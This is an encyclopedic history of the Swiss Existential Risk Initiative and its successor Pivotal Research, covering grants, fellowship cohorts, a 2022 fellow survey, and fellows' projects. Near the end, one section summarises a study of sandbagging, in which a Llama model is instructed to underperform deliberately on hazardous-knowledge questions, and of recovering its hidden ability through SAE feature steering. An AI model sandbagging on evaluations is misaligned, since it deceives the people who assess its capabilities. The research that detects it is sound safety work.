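# The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and Pivotal Research

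## The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, 2021 to 2023

Pivotal Research runs a research fellowship in London on large-scale risks to humanity, chiefly those from advanced artificial intelligence. The organisation began in Switzerland in 2021 as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and held three summer programmes under that name. When Pivotal Research (2024) announced the change of name, it described that year's fellowship as its fourth.

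An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a broader category that also includes severe worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

CHERI grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them are longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who might live in the far future and so see human extinction as one of the worst things that could happen. An earlier version of the entry *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, described CHERI as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland that aimed to draw students,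 researchers and professors into work on reducing global catastrophic risks (GCRs).

CHERI worked mainly through a mentored research fellowship. Fellows, who were usually students in these years, received a stipend to spend several weeks on one research question. Each had a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually worked elsewhere, to guide the project. Fellows found out whether research suited them and left with a piece of work to show and some contacts. Funders got an early look at people who might enter the field.

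### The first grants

In spring 2021, Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva, the local effective altruism group, obtained the starting money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant-maker within the movement. The fund gave her $34,064 for a six-week programme on global catastrophic risks for up to ten students in Switzerland, or about $3,400 a student if every place was filled. The grant was roughly 2% of the $1.65 million in that round.

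Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the decision in the fund's report on the round, *May 2021* (2021). EA Geneva had introduced what Gooen called a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, though most then left for jobs elsewhere. Geneva is also one of the two main United Nations hubs, and much of the local EA work dealt with the UN. The group had run in-person events before without notable trouble, and ten students seemed manageable.

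However, nobody had run the programme before, and planning was still at an early stage. Some advisers (by which Gooen mainly meant mentors for the students) had agreed to take part, but Nederlof needed more, and Gooen used the report to invite volunteers. Gooen's larger doubt was how many promising students would be left for the programme, since strong students at Swiss universities could go to other summer programmes instead. Those programmes, including the one at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), took applicants from all over the world.

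A summer programme with similar goals at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, raised Gooen's estimate. Gooen thought that programme was good but smaller than ideal, and it was not running in 2021. This is fairly indirect evidence for a new programme in Geneva, since FHI had a research staff and a reputation that EA Geneva lacked. Gooen treated the grant partly as a way for the fund to learn who would come and what they would write, and a successful programme might be copied in other cities with active EA groups. Gooen did not expect the projects themselves to be of much direct use, and valued them as hints of later, more useful work.

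The doubt about numbers soon eased when other summer programmes ran out of room and unexpectedly referred four extra students to CHERI. CHERI told the students that they could come but that it might not be able to pay them. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues record a second LTFF grant, of $11,094 to Effective Altruism Switzerland, to cover stipends, staff hours and retreat costs for the four that summer.

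Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, was unsure how good such a new programme would be but saw reasons to support it. With FHI's programme cancelled, there might be too few summer places for students who could become very strong researchers, and Bergal thought some students would learn a good deal from even a loosely structured setting. Bergal also worried about how it would affect a cohort if only some members were paid. The referrals are evidence of unmet demand across these programmes in 2021, but not much evidence of how many strong candidates Switzerland had of its own, which was Gooen's original question.

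### Three summers

CHERI first aimed the 2021 programme at students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, including those just starting or finishing their degrees. It seems to have later opened the programme to candidates from elsewhere in Europe, as demand that summer was higher than expected. The two grants paid for at most fourteen places. The size of the cohort is unclear because neither grant report gives the number of students who took part.

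The 2022 programme is the best documented of CHERI's three, because its organisers supplied details for a joint survey of fellows at CHERI, SERI and the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). It ran for eight weeks, from 4 July to 28 August. About 80 people applied and 21 took part, a much larger share than at SERI (33 of about 325) or CERI (24 of about 650).

Selection had two rounds. Applicants first submitted either a one-page project proposal or five possible research questions. Those who advanced had an interview and completed a questionnaire assessing their reasoning, which included a short essay. The team then matched fellows with mentors from its network based on the fellows' preferences.

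Acceptance rates are a poor guide to quality here, because Nederlof and her team deliberately accepted some applicants who knew nothing of existential risk research. CHERI advertised through EA channels and Swiss university newsletters, and most applicants who were new to the field came through the newsletters. The team reasoned that a student already committed to the field would probably find a place in another programme anyway, so CHERI might make more difference to a newcomer, even though a newcomer was a riskier choice.

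Each fellow received CHF 6,000, about $6,000 at the time, and CHERI also covered travel and accommodation for the time together. Fellows worked remotely for most of the eight weeks. The plan was to meet in person for a week at the start and a weekend at the end, with two optional co-working events in between. A small group of fellows also arranged a stay together on their own.

The format changed in 2023. CHERI (2023) invited fellows to Geneva for the full eight weeks, from 3 July to 27 August, and asked for people who could do research full-time. The stipend was $5,500, slightly less than the year before, but accommodation was now free for the whole stay and CHERI helped with travel costs. Fellows would share an office at a policy hub with access to the UN library, and researchers from around Europe would give talks and workshops.

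Being in Geneva also shaped CHERI's research topics. CHERI said it was particularly eager to host fellows interested in the governance of global catastrophic risks because of its links with policy organisations, though it also welcomed technical projects. Gooen had pointed to this advantage of Geneva two years earlier, but a mostly remote programme could make little use of it.

Bachelor's, master's and doctoral students in any discipline could apply, as could anyone starting or finishing a degree in 2023, and CHERI offered help with short-stay visas. Tobias Häberli posted the announcement on 27 March, and applications closed on 16 April. Applicants first completed short tasks that took an hour to an hour and a half, and some then had a 20-minute interview. Decisions were due by 28 April. The announcement does not include the number of places, and the size of the 2023 cohort is unclear.

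Naomi Nederlof led CHERI as a second job for at least part of this period. Her staff profile at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, lists her as CHERI's executive director alongside her work at the Centre, where she led the evaluation of grants to local groups. She had earlier directed EA Geneva and EA Switzerland.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has supported much of the work on catastrophic risks, also recommended two grants to CHERI for the summer fellowship, totaling $286,500. That is more than six times what the LTFF gave in its two grants of 2021. Housing a cohort in Geneva for two months costs more than paying stipends to people who work from home, but without a cohort size for 2023, the cost per fellow can't be calculated and compared with the first year's.

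### What the fellows worked on

Much of the surviving output is posts on the EA Forum. The forum's entry on the organisation lists them, but a listing does not prove that a post came out of the fellowship. In the four projects below, the fellows thank CHERI or state that they did the work in its programme.

Rémi T, an economics student in the 2021 cohort, and Siméon, a student at SERI, spent two months co-writing a piece on whether economists should work on preventing and preparing for pandemics. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for economics papers on epidemics and found that the number rose sharply after COVID-19 arrived. They judged that only about one in three of the recent papers was very relevant to preparedness, and very few mentioned future pandemics in their abstracts.

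They had first guessed that 10 to 50 economists would be working on preparedness in five years. They raised this to about 100 because COVID-19 had made the field easier to enter, and enough people might stay for it to become a small speciality. A more crowded field weakens the case for joining it, but they still concluded that pandemics were among the problems where economists could make the most difference. They argued mainly by analogy with climate change, another global problem that natural scientists understand best but to which economists have contributed a lot. The rest of the piece lists research questions, such as how to weigh the costs and benefits of biological research that others could misuse, or how to design insurance that pays out early in an outbreak, when money does the most good. The two stressed that they were students who knew little about how pandemics work.

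Benedikt Schmidt, also a fellow in 2021, took up a problem in decision theory. People tend to prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, and economists call this ambiguity aversion. Schmidt asked whether an altruist with this preference should work on reducing existential risk or on some nearer project with more certain results. The model in the analysis gives an act $f$ the value

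$$V(f) = \alpha \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)] + (1-\alpha) \max_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

where $C$ is the set of probability estimates the person considers possible, $E_p[u(f)]$ is the expected utility of the act under one of these estimates, and $\alpha$ measures pessimism. At $\alpha = 1$ only the worst estimate counts.

Schmidt compared two extreme cases, using made-up payoffs. In the first, working on existential risk is certain to prevent a catastrophe, but the catastrophe might not have happened anyway. The risk work yields 100 either way, while the near-term project yields 1 if the catastrophe was coming and 101 if it was not, so an ambiguity-averse person chooses the risk work. In the second, the risk work is necessary to prevent the catastrophe but may fail. It yields 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while the near-term project yields 1 either way, so the same person chooses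 the near-term project. Schmidt thought the second case was closer to reality, since we can more plausibly know that some intervention is needed than that it will be enough. If so, ambiguity aversion counts against working on existential risk.

How strongly it does so depends on numbers the example leaves open. If the person has no idea of the chance of success, so that $C$ runs from 0 to 1, the risky option in the second case is worth $100(1-\alpha)$, and the near-term project is better only when $\alpha$ is above 0.99. If the person is sure that the chance is at most 2%, the risky option is worth $2(1-\alpha)$, and the near-term project is better once $\alpha$ passes 0.5. Schmidt then gave a general version with variables in place of the numbers, and acknowledged that the model simplifies a great deal.

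For the third project, Eleos Arete Citrini, another member of the first cohort, wrote a research agenda on the values of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems across as wide a range of fields as humans can. The agenda concerns metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether moral truths exist. It consists mostly of open questions, such as whether a machine that cannot feel anything could have moral duties.

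Citrini defended the orthogonality thesis, which denies that greater intelligence automatically brings better goals. Somebody who rejects the thesis might expect a sufficiently clever machine to discover what is right and then do it. Citrini replied that this requires extreme confidence that any agent who recognises a moral truth will feel moved to act on it, and that nobody should be that confident when an error would be so harmful. The agenda also warns against permanently fixing the values of the first AGI early on, and against deliberately leaving it without human values. Citrini had begun with only a few dozen hours of background in metaethics and credited much of the progress to weekly video calls with the mentor, François Jaquet.

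*Risks from bad space governance* (2023), from Yannick Muehlhaeuser's project in the 2022 programme, classifies the harms that could result from poor rules for space, or from having none. Some could occur in the next few centuries. A country that is weak on Earth could invest in satellites to gain a military advantage, and a technique for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Other harms concern the very long run. Self-replicating probes might be impossible to call back once launched, and distant settlements that cannot trust one another could spend most of their resources on defence. Muehlhaeuser rated the exhaustion of nearby resources, such as the ice at the Moon's poles, well below the other risks.

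The piece is a typology and does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Muehlhaeuser had planned a longer series but decided not to continue it, and almost a year after the programme published the drafts as they were. Muehlhaeuser had spent a good part of the summer on a research agenda for another group, the Space Futures Initiative.

Two of these four projects are largely lists of questions for other people to answer and a third is a classification, which is about what Gooen had predicted of summer projects. Gooen saw such projects mainly as hints of more useful work to come, so the fellows' later work matters. In a hiring notice for the 2024 programme, CHERI wrote that earlier fellows had gone on to publish AI governance research with leading organisations, shape policy on catastrophic risks inside government and become technical AI safety researchers. CHERI named none of them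 and gave no count, so the notice doesn't show whether such careers were common among the three cohorts or limited to a few people, some of whom might have ended up in the same jobs without CHERI.

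## What the 2022 survey of fellows found

In summer 2022, fellows at CHERI, SERI and CERI answered the same questions about their career plans, skills and contacts. L Rudolf L ran the survey and published the results that September. The idea came from a conversation with Nederlof at an effective altruism conference in London earlier that year.

All three programmes paid people to spend the summer on an existential-risk project with a mentor. They differed in how they chose fellows and how much time the fellows spent together, so L Rudolf L saw a chance for a natural experiment on which differences mattered. Each programme already ran its own feedback survey, but shared questions made the answers comparable.

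| | SERI (Stanford) | CHERI (Switzerland) | CERI (Cambridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applications | about 325 | about 80 | about 650 |
| Participants | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Participants as a share of applications | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Format | 12 in person, 21 remote | mostly remote, with a week and a weekend together | living and working together |
| Stipend | $7,500 | about $6,000 | about $7,060 |

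CHERI had greatly raised its planned stipend to match the other two, and it paid as much per week as SERI. Almost every fellow who answered was happy with the stipend.

The comparison is weak as an experiment because the three groups of fellows differed before they started. For example, CERI's application included an essay that took about two hours, which probably put off people with only a passing interest. A difference between the groups at the end of the summer could therefore come from selection as easily as from the programmes themselves. L Rudolf L also had a link to CERI, having helped design its application process, but did not run its fellowship day to day.

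### Who answered

Fellows received one questionnaire at the start of the summer, one in the middle and one at the end. A fellow's programme, research area and gender would often have been enough to identify them, so L Rudolf L asked for these only in the last questionnaire. So that their answers could be linked, fellows entered the same anonymous code each time, which was either based on personal details or a random number. Twice, different fellows used the same code, and L Rudolf L discarded four sets of answers as a result.

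The three programmes had 78 participants in total, of whom 68 filled in at least one questionnaire and 50 completed the last one. L Rudolf L could link 29 of those 50 to a response to the middle questionnaire and 25 to a response to the first, so evidence about how individual fellows changed comes from about a third of the participants. The organisers set aside time for the forms and sent reminders, but fellows who had lost interest or were struggling may still have been less likely to fill in the last one, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should.

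The loss is worse for CHERI alone. An answer from the start of the summer can be assigned to CHERI only if the same fellow also completed the last questionnaire and entered the same code. At least five CHERI fellows meet that condition, since L Rudolf L describes four marked falls and one large rise among them, but the exact number is unclear. If CHERI fellows responded at the same rate as everyone else, about 13 completed the last questionnaire and about seven can be followed from start to finish. In a group of seven, one estimate dropping from 0.8 to 0.1 lowers the average by 0.1.

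### Career plans

L Rudolf L asked fellows for the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was already about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. L Rudolf L suggested a ceiling effect, since an estimate of 0.8 has little room to increase.

CHERI fellows were about one standard deviation less committed than the others, and their estimates moved more over the summer. Four of them became much less likely to expect such a career, while another had the largest increase in the survey. A ceiling effect can't explain this pattern, because people who start lower have more room to rise.

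How seriously to take the gap depends on the numbers. With seven CHERI fellows and 18 others, and treating them as random samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{18}} \approx 0.45$$

standard deviations. The true gap at the start could then be anywhere from close to zero to nearly two standard deviations. CHERI fellows probably were less committed, but the survey is much too small to measure by how much, and four falls among perhaps seven people say little about what CHERI's programme does on average.

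A fall is also not necessarily a bad result, because someone who learns in eight weeks that research on existential risk doesn't suit them may have avoided several years in the wrong career. L Rudolf L asked which careers fellows were considering only at the start, so it's unclear what the four preferred by the end. The most common plans across the three programmes at the start were research (often a PhD), technical work on AI safety, and building the movement's communities.

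The first questionnaire also included a question about the counterfactual: what would fellows have done if the programme had rejected them? The most common answers were

- an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism,
- research or study on their own,
- nothing related to their careers that summer, and
- a job within effective altruism on some other problem.

A place at another of these programmes was not among the most common answers, which suggests that the three were mostly not competing for people who would have done a similar programme anyway. But the answers only cover one summer. A fellow who would have done an ordinary internship in 2022 might still have joined the field a year later, and with an average of 0.8 at the start, many seem to have expected to. For those fellows, most of the benefit would have to come from better skills, contacts or credentials.

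### Working together and working remotely

Fellows named networking as one of the most valuable parts of the programmes, and the format seems to have made a large difference to it. By the end of the summer, fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking roughly four others for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with roughly ten for fellows who had spent some or all of the time together. Remote fellows also felt less part of a group and expected to stay in touch with about two people, while the others expected to stay in touch with about five.

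CHERI wanted to test whether a short time together would bring most of the benefits of a whole summer in one place. On these measures, partly in-person fellows did about as well as fully in-person ones. However, nearly all the partly in-person fellows outside SERI were at CHERI, and nearly all of CERI's fellows were fully in person, so the effect of the format is hard to separate from other differences between the two programmes. A comparison within SERI, which had fellows in all three formats, would separate them better, though people who could travel may have differed from people who couldn't.

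Fellows at all three programmes rated their enjoyment at around 8 or 9 out of 10, with ratings about a point higher at CERI than at the other two. This is some reason to prefer a full summer together, which CHERI offered in 2023.

CHERI's mentors scored slightly lower on average for both usefulness and friendliness, though scores varied a lot. Three CHERI fellows estimated they had lost between 30 and 100 hours to organisational problems. At 40 hours a week, 100 hours is almost a third of an eight-week programme. L Rudolf L thought some fellows might have misread the question and counted any time that ideal circumstances would have saved. All three otherwise seemed to enjoy the summer.

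### Why CHERI's fellows were less committed

L Rudolf L pointed first to CHERI's much smaller applicant pool. Perhaps a programme needs a large pool to find enough committed people, or perhaps CHERI reached less committed parts of the effective altruism community. SERI and CERI may also have given more weight to commitment when choosing fellows.

Naomi Nederlof replied that the small pool might be part of the explanation, but that CHERI had also deliberately taken a chance on some newcomers because it expected a larger counterfactual effect from them.

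The argument for this bet is that a programme can raise the estimate of someone who starts at 0.8 by at most 0.2, but that of someone who starts at 0.3 by up to 0.7. The bet succeeds on this measure only if newcomers' estimates rise on average, and the survey provides no good evidence that they did. The answers about alternatives also weaken CHERI's assumption that committed applicants would find a place elsewhere. If few fellows at any of the programmes would otherwise have gone to another, rejecting a committed applicant may be a greater loss than CHERI assumed.

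A similar fellowship at the University of Chicago that summer, where about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the field, provides some evidence that newcomers can change a lot. Its organiser saw a dramatic increase in how important the new fellows thought the work was, and many said for the first time that they intended to do it. Nandini Shiralkar, who founded CERI, called this promising but noted that many features of a programme could affect such answers. Shiralkar added that because CERI had so many applicants for each place, it might have selected more for people already engaged with existential risk. If so, part of the gap arose because the Cambridge fellows were unusually committed, rather than because of anything unusual about CHERI.

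CHERI's application records could help separate the two explanations. If all 80 or so applicants had answered the question about their careers, CHERI could compare the 21 fellows with the people it turned down. If the fellows were about as committed, the pool would explain the gap. If they were less committed, Nederlof's deliberate choice would explain at least some of it. A second test would be to recalculate the gap without the fellows CHERI chose as newcomers. Both explanations are probably partly right, since CHERI's notices in university newsletters brought newcomers into the pool before it selected anyone.

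Whether newcomers were worth accepting depends on what they did later. The best test would have been to choose at random among newcomers who narrowly qualified, then follow both those accepted and those rejected. Even then, a 2022 fellow who entered the field straight after the programme could not reach five years in it before late 2027.

### Learning research without becoming more comfortable with it

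Fellows also listed learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer. They rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of similar length. This is only weak evidence for the programmes, because 5.7 is close to the scale's midpoint of 5.5. Many fellows had also probably never done such an internship. In *Announcing ERA*, her December 2022 post on the new organisation that took over CERI's fellowship, Shiralkar wrote that more than 60% of CERI's fellows that year had been undergraduates.

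Yet overall, fellows were no more comfortable at the end with doing a significant research project, defined as one lasting at least a year, with a mentor but with many of the ideas coming from the fellow. Many became slightly more comfortable, and a few became much less so. As a check, L Rudolf L asked the same question about entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation or running a conference. Comfort with those rose more than comfort with research at all three programmes, although the programmes were meant to teach research.

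The way L Rudolf L asked about value may explain part of the puzzle. Fellows ticked the parts of the programme they found most valuable, so their answers show only relative value. A fellow who learned only a little about research could still have ticked that option if the other parts had been less valuable.

Other explanations are possible. Many fellows were already comfortable with research and had little room to improve. L Rudolf L suggested that others might have become better at research while also discovering how hard it is. They may also not have improved much but wanted to believe they had.

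Research on medical education gives some support to the idea that skill rose while comfort didn't. *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence* (Zhao and D'Eon, 2020) argues that comfort reflects willingness to attempt a task, while competence is the ability to do it. It also warns about response shift, in which people judge themselves by a higher standard once they know more. A fellow who rates herself 7 in both July and August may have improved a good deal if her standard for a 7 has risen.

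How large is this effect? Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results*, tested it on 83 medical students in a six-week course. The students rated themselves on 33 specific learning objectives before the course and again at the end, when they also rated their starting level in hindsight. On a scale where 1 was best and 6 worst, the researchers calculated the group's gain as

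$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mu_{\text{before}} - \mu_{\text{after}}}{\mu_{\text{before}} - 1} \times 100\%,$$

where each $\mu$ is an average rating. This is the share of the possible improvement that the students achieved. The average gain was 58.9% with the original starting ratings and 62.2% with the ones given in hindsight. Response shift of that size could hide a small improvement among the fellows but not a large one. The shift might be larger for a year-long research project, which is much vaguer than a question about the risk factors for heart disease.

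Ratings given in hindsight can also overstate improvement. Schiekirka and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which students reported considerable improvement after a course that had not worked, perhaps because they assumed it must have taught them something. People who put a lot of effort into a project may likewise overestimate what they learned. Both problems could have inflated the 5.7, which fellows gave only at the end.

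Better questions would narrow this down. Zhao and D'Eon recommend asking participants after a programme to rate specific abilities, first as they are now and then as they were at the start. If fellows rated their starting level lower in hindsight than they had in July, that would suggest response shift, though they might also do so because they expected to have improved. L Rudolf L agreed that the main need was a measure that didn't rely on self-ratings, and asking fellows' mentors would be the easiest way to get one. For a stricter test, researchers outside the programme could grade short proposals written by each fellow in the first and last weeks, without knowing which came first.

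## The new name and the move to London, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 the organisation was still recruiting staff as CHERI. On 3 April it became Pivotal Research and announced that its summer fellowship would take place in London. It said it had changed its name because its projects now reached beyond Switzerland. One commenter pointed out that effective altruism already had a contest called Pivotal.

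Naomi Nederlof stepped down as director and became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, who had been CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker took over as co-directors. Räuker had been a research manager for technical AI safety at ERA, the Cambridge organisation that had taken over CERI's fellowship. He had also published advice on managing early-career researchers.

### The argument over location

A commenter named Oscar asked why the fellowship was leaving Switzerland. London already had many projects on existential risk, so fellows would meet more people there and might get better access to mentors. But a London fellowship would be harder to tell apart from ERA and from MATS, a mentored AI safety programme that began in Berkeley. Mainland Europe had fewer fellowships, so a place there might make more difference than another in England.

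Pivotal largely agreed with these points and said it had moved mainly because Switzerland's network of people working on GCRs was small. Its experience outside the established centres suggested that a fellowship alone is a poor way to build a new centre, because it runs for only part of the year and few people stay afterwards. Ozzie Gooen had noted a similar loss of researchers from Geneva in 2021.

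Access to mentors mattered less than Oscar had supposed, because Pivotal expected most fellows and mentors to meet online wherever the fellowship took place. The case for London therefore depends mostly on who else is in the office. Fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. In 2024 it also housed BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; and an extension programme for MATS participants.

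The networking results of the 2022 survey support having a shared office in any city, and CHERI had already offered one in Geneva. London adds daily contact with researchers outside the cohort, which the survey did not measure.

Pivotal said less in its reply about the neglect of mainland Europe. It paid towards travel and accommodation, so students from the continent could still take part, but the region lost a programme that brought researchers together there. Pivotal said it saw value in diversification and was considering other projects outside the established centres.

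It also stressed that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organisation. The organisation's current legal seat is unclear. *Pivotal Research*, a profile on the job board Global Talent Jobs, lists both Geneva and London as locations but does not give a legal seat.

### Three cohorts and a narrower subject

Pivotal ran one cohort in 2024 and scheduled two for 2025. All three programmes lasted nine weeks and offered a £5,000 stipend, weekday meals and support for travel and accommodation.

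| | Fourth cohort | Fifth cohort | Sixth cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 July to 30 August 2024 | 3 February to 4 April 2025 | 30 June to 29 August 2025 |
| Subjects | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity | Technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, technical AI governance, AI-related biology |
| Selection | Fellows first, then mentors | Fellows first, then mentors | Mentors first |

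Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as people intend, while AI governance deals with the laws and institutions around them. Technical AI governance lies between the two and includes methods for checking whether a developer has kept to an agreement.

The 2024 call still described the aim as reducing GCRs, but it concentrated on emerging technologies, which already left little room for some of the topics CHERI fellows had chosen, such as space governance. In its review of the summer, Pivotal Research (2024) counted 15 fellows: seven in AI governance, six in technical AI safety and two in biosecurity. So 13 of the 15 were working on AI before Pivotal changed the list of subjects.

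For summer 2025, Pivotal replaced biosecurity with the overlap between AI and biology. A fellow could still study whether AI models help people make dangerous pathogens, but a project on pandemic insurance, an idea from the 2021 cohort, would no longer fit. Judging by the 2024 numbers, the change affected only a small part of the cohort. Biosecurity returned in 2026 as a separate fellowship, which Tobias Häberli helped announce.

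### Choosing mentors before fellows

The sixth cohort also had a new selection process. In summer 2024, as Pivotal Research (2024) explained to applicants, the process began with the applicant's own idea:

1. The applicant submitted a preliminary research proposal.
2. Pivotal chose the fellows.
3. Its research managers, the staff who guide fellows through the programme, helped each one improve the proposal.
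4. Fellows and research managers then looked for a suitable mentor.

Pivotal planned the same order for the fifth cohort. That autumn, Pivotal Research (2024) advertised for research managers to help choose the fellows, refine their projects and pair them with mentors. The full-time salary was £42,000 a year.

Pivotal Research (2025) reversed the order for the sixth cohort:

1. Pivotal found mentors who were already working on open questions and had specific directions in which a fellow could contribute.
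2. It published information about them.
3. Applicants applied to one or more of these mentors.
4. Fellows therefore started with a mentor and a research direction already in place.

Applicants could still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor, but Pivotal said this was no longer its main focus and recommended that they also apply to ERA. The two fellowships now suited somewhat different applicants, which partly addresses Oscar's worry about their similarity.

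Pivotal argued that the change would give projects a clear scope from the start, set by people who had thought about which contributions would be most valuable. This matters in a nine-week programme, where a fellow who spends two weeks settling on a question has used more than a fifth of the time. The new order also keeps Pivotal from accepting fellows for whom no good mentor is available.

Choosing from a list of mentors mainly disadvantages people with good ideas that no listed mentor shares. Newcomers may also find it harder to judge which mentor to choose, or to show that they would be useful to a specialist. In 2024 Pivotal said it was particularly excited about applicants with little experience but a deep interest in GCR research, much as CHERI had taken chances on newcomers in 2022. The 2025 call did not repeat that statement.

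Results can also depend on how many people apply to each mentor. If 40 people apply to one mentor and five to another, and each mentor has one place, the second-best of the 40 may be stronger than the best of the five and still miss out. Applying to several mentors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Pivotal gave reasons for the new model but no measurements. Because the matching route stayed open, Pivotal could compare the projects of fellows from each route, though the two groups would probably also differ in experience.

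### Grants since 2024

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, continued to fund the fellowship. Its grant page, *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024*, gives the amount as CHF 354,860, or about $395,608. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the award to March 2024 in *Pivotal Research* (2024).

This was 38% more than the $286,500 of 2023. Divided among 15 fellows, it comes to about $26,400 each, and the stipend was roughly a quarter of that. The actual cost per fellow could be higher if Pivotal had other income that summer, or lower if it spent some of the grant later.

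Good Ventures lists a larger grant in November 2024 of £663,000 (about $836,507) for Pivotal's fellowship programmes. If Pivotal spent it on the two cohorts of 2025, they had an average of about $418,000 each, 6% more than the 2024 cohort. Most of the increase would then have paid for a second cohort rather than higher spending on each one.

The March grant was in Swiss francs and the November grant was in pounds. The change is consistent with the organisation's costs having moved to London, but it is weak evidence of where the organisation had its legal seat.

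### Research under the new name

The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research* page has fellows' research alongside other posts, such as an April Fools' announcement about a Pivotal trademark. Some of the four projects below are more closely linked to Pivotal than others.

One 2024 fellow, who thanked the fellowship for funding the work, asked how likely the US government is to control the first AGI. The fellow used a set of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023 that the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled. The government counted as controlling an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. With shared projects counted as fractions, 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations met this definition, a base rate of 28%.

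The rate was 35% in times of war or cold war and 19% in peacetime. It was also higher for projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more (38%) than for cheaper ones (24%). Since AGI will probably be expensive and may arrive in a tense period, the fellow gave 30% to 31% as an illustrative adjusted figure. The fellow found no clear decline in the rate of government control over time.

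These are very small numbers. Even if the cases were a random sample of relevant technologies, the standard error of the base rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{27.5}} \approx 0.086,$$

so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 45%. The gap between wartime and peacetime is only about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. The fellow called the results exploratory and meant them as a starting point for other forecasters.

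A commenter raised a more basic problem with the data, which classify the aeroplane as free of government control even though the big American manufacturers worked for the government during the Second World War. The fellow replied that the label refers to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation. The commenter answered that AI would then count as private too, because early work on neural networks had little government involvement. The fellow responded that nobody yet knows which step towards AGI will be crucial, so a mixture of early and late stages is a reasonable comparison. The 28% therefore depends partly on when each technology counts as invented, and a different choice could change it a good deal.

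In the 2025 technical project *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, Jordine, Hoang Khiem and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They tried to recover the hidden ability by changing the model's internal activity. Jordine worked on the project during the fellowship, and Pivotal provided some of the computing power.

The team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that the company Goodfire had built for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. An SAE is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. Researchers can then steer the model by strengthening or weakening one feature while the model answers. One feature in Goodfire's SAE was automatically labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage".

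The team gave Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when the instructions told it to sandbag. They then steered the sandbagging model with 15 features, at two strengths in each direction, and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}.$$

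A value of 1 means that steering restored all the lost accuracy.

Some features related to testing or sandbagging restored part of it. They did about as well as features for expertise and truthfulness, and better than unrelated ones. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, which the team couldn't explain, and several features they had expected to help had no significant effect. Adding a sentence that told the model it was in real use, not in a test, also worked, though the team doubted this would fool a model that was competent at sandbagging.

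The team acknowledged that steering may have worked partly by disrupting the model. Disruption alone could raise the score because the sandbagging model scored below chance. With four possible answers to each question, random guessing would get 25% right, which counts as a recovery of 0.22 although it reveals no hidden knowledge. A commenter asked for a comparison with steering in a random direction, which would help separate the effect of disruption from the recovery of hidden knowledge. The team judged SAE steering less effective than earlier methods that add random noise to a model.

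The sandbagging was also artificial, since the model was following an instruction. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* (2026) examined the related question of whether a smaller Llama model's internal representation of being in a test causes sandbagging or merely accompanies it. According to the title, the representation detects the test but not the sabotage.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), by Michel Justen, is less clearly linked to Pivotal. Justen published it on 16 August, while the summer cohort was in London, and the EA Forum lists it under Pivotal, but the acknowledgements don't mention the fellowship.

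Justen asked how the US government could win international agreements by sharing the benefits of advanced AI. Earlier work had mostly treated such sharing as a matter of global welfare, but Justen treated it as a trade, with the Marshall Plan as a precedent. For example, the United States might give allies monitored access to its best models if they agreed to stop the spread of AI weapons. It might also share benefits to protect its lead, which could give its developers time to slow down for safety work.

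Much of the argument depends on a distinction between sharing benefits, such as money or medical technology, and sharing power, such as a veto over the development of new models. Sharing power changes the balance of power between two countries, while sharing benefits leaves it roughly as it was. Justen thought that China, for instance, might not give up its most advanced AI projects for benefits alone, because the United States could later break its promise and keep control of the technology.

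Inspections, treaties and agreements carried out in small, reversible steps could make promises more credible. But a country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, and Justen left that problem open. Countries might also speed up their AI programmes in order to be paid to slow them down.

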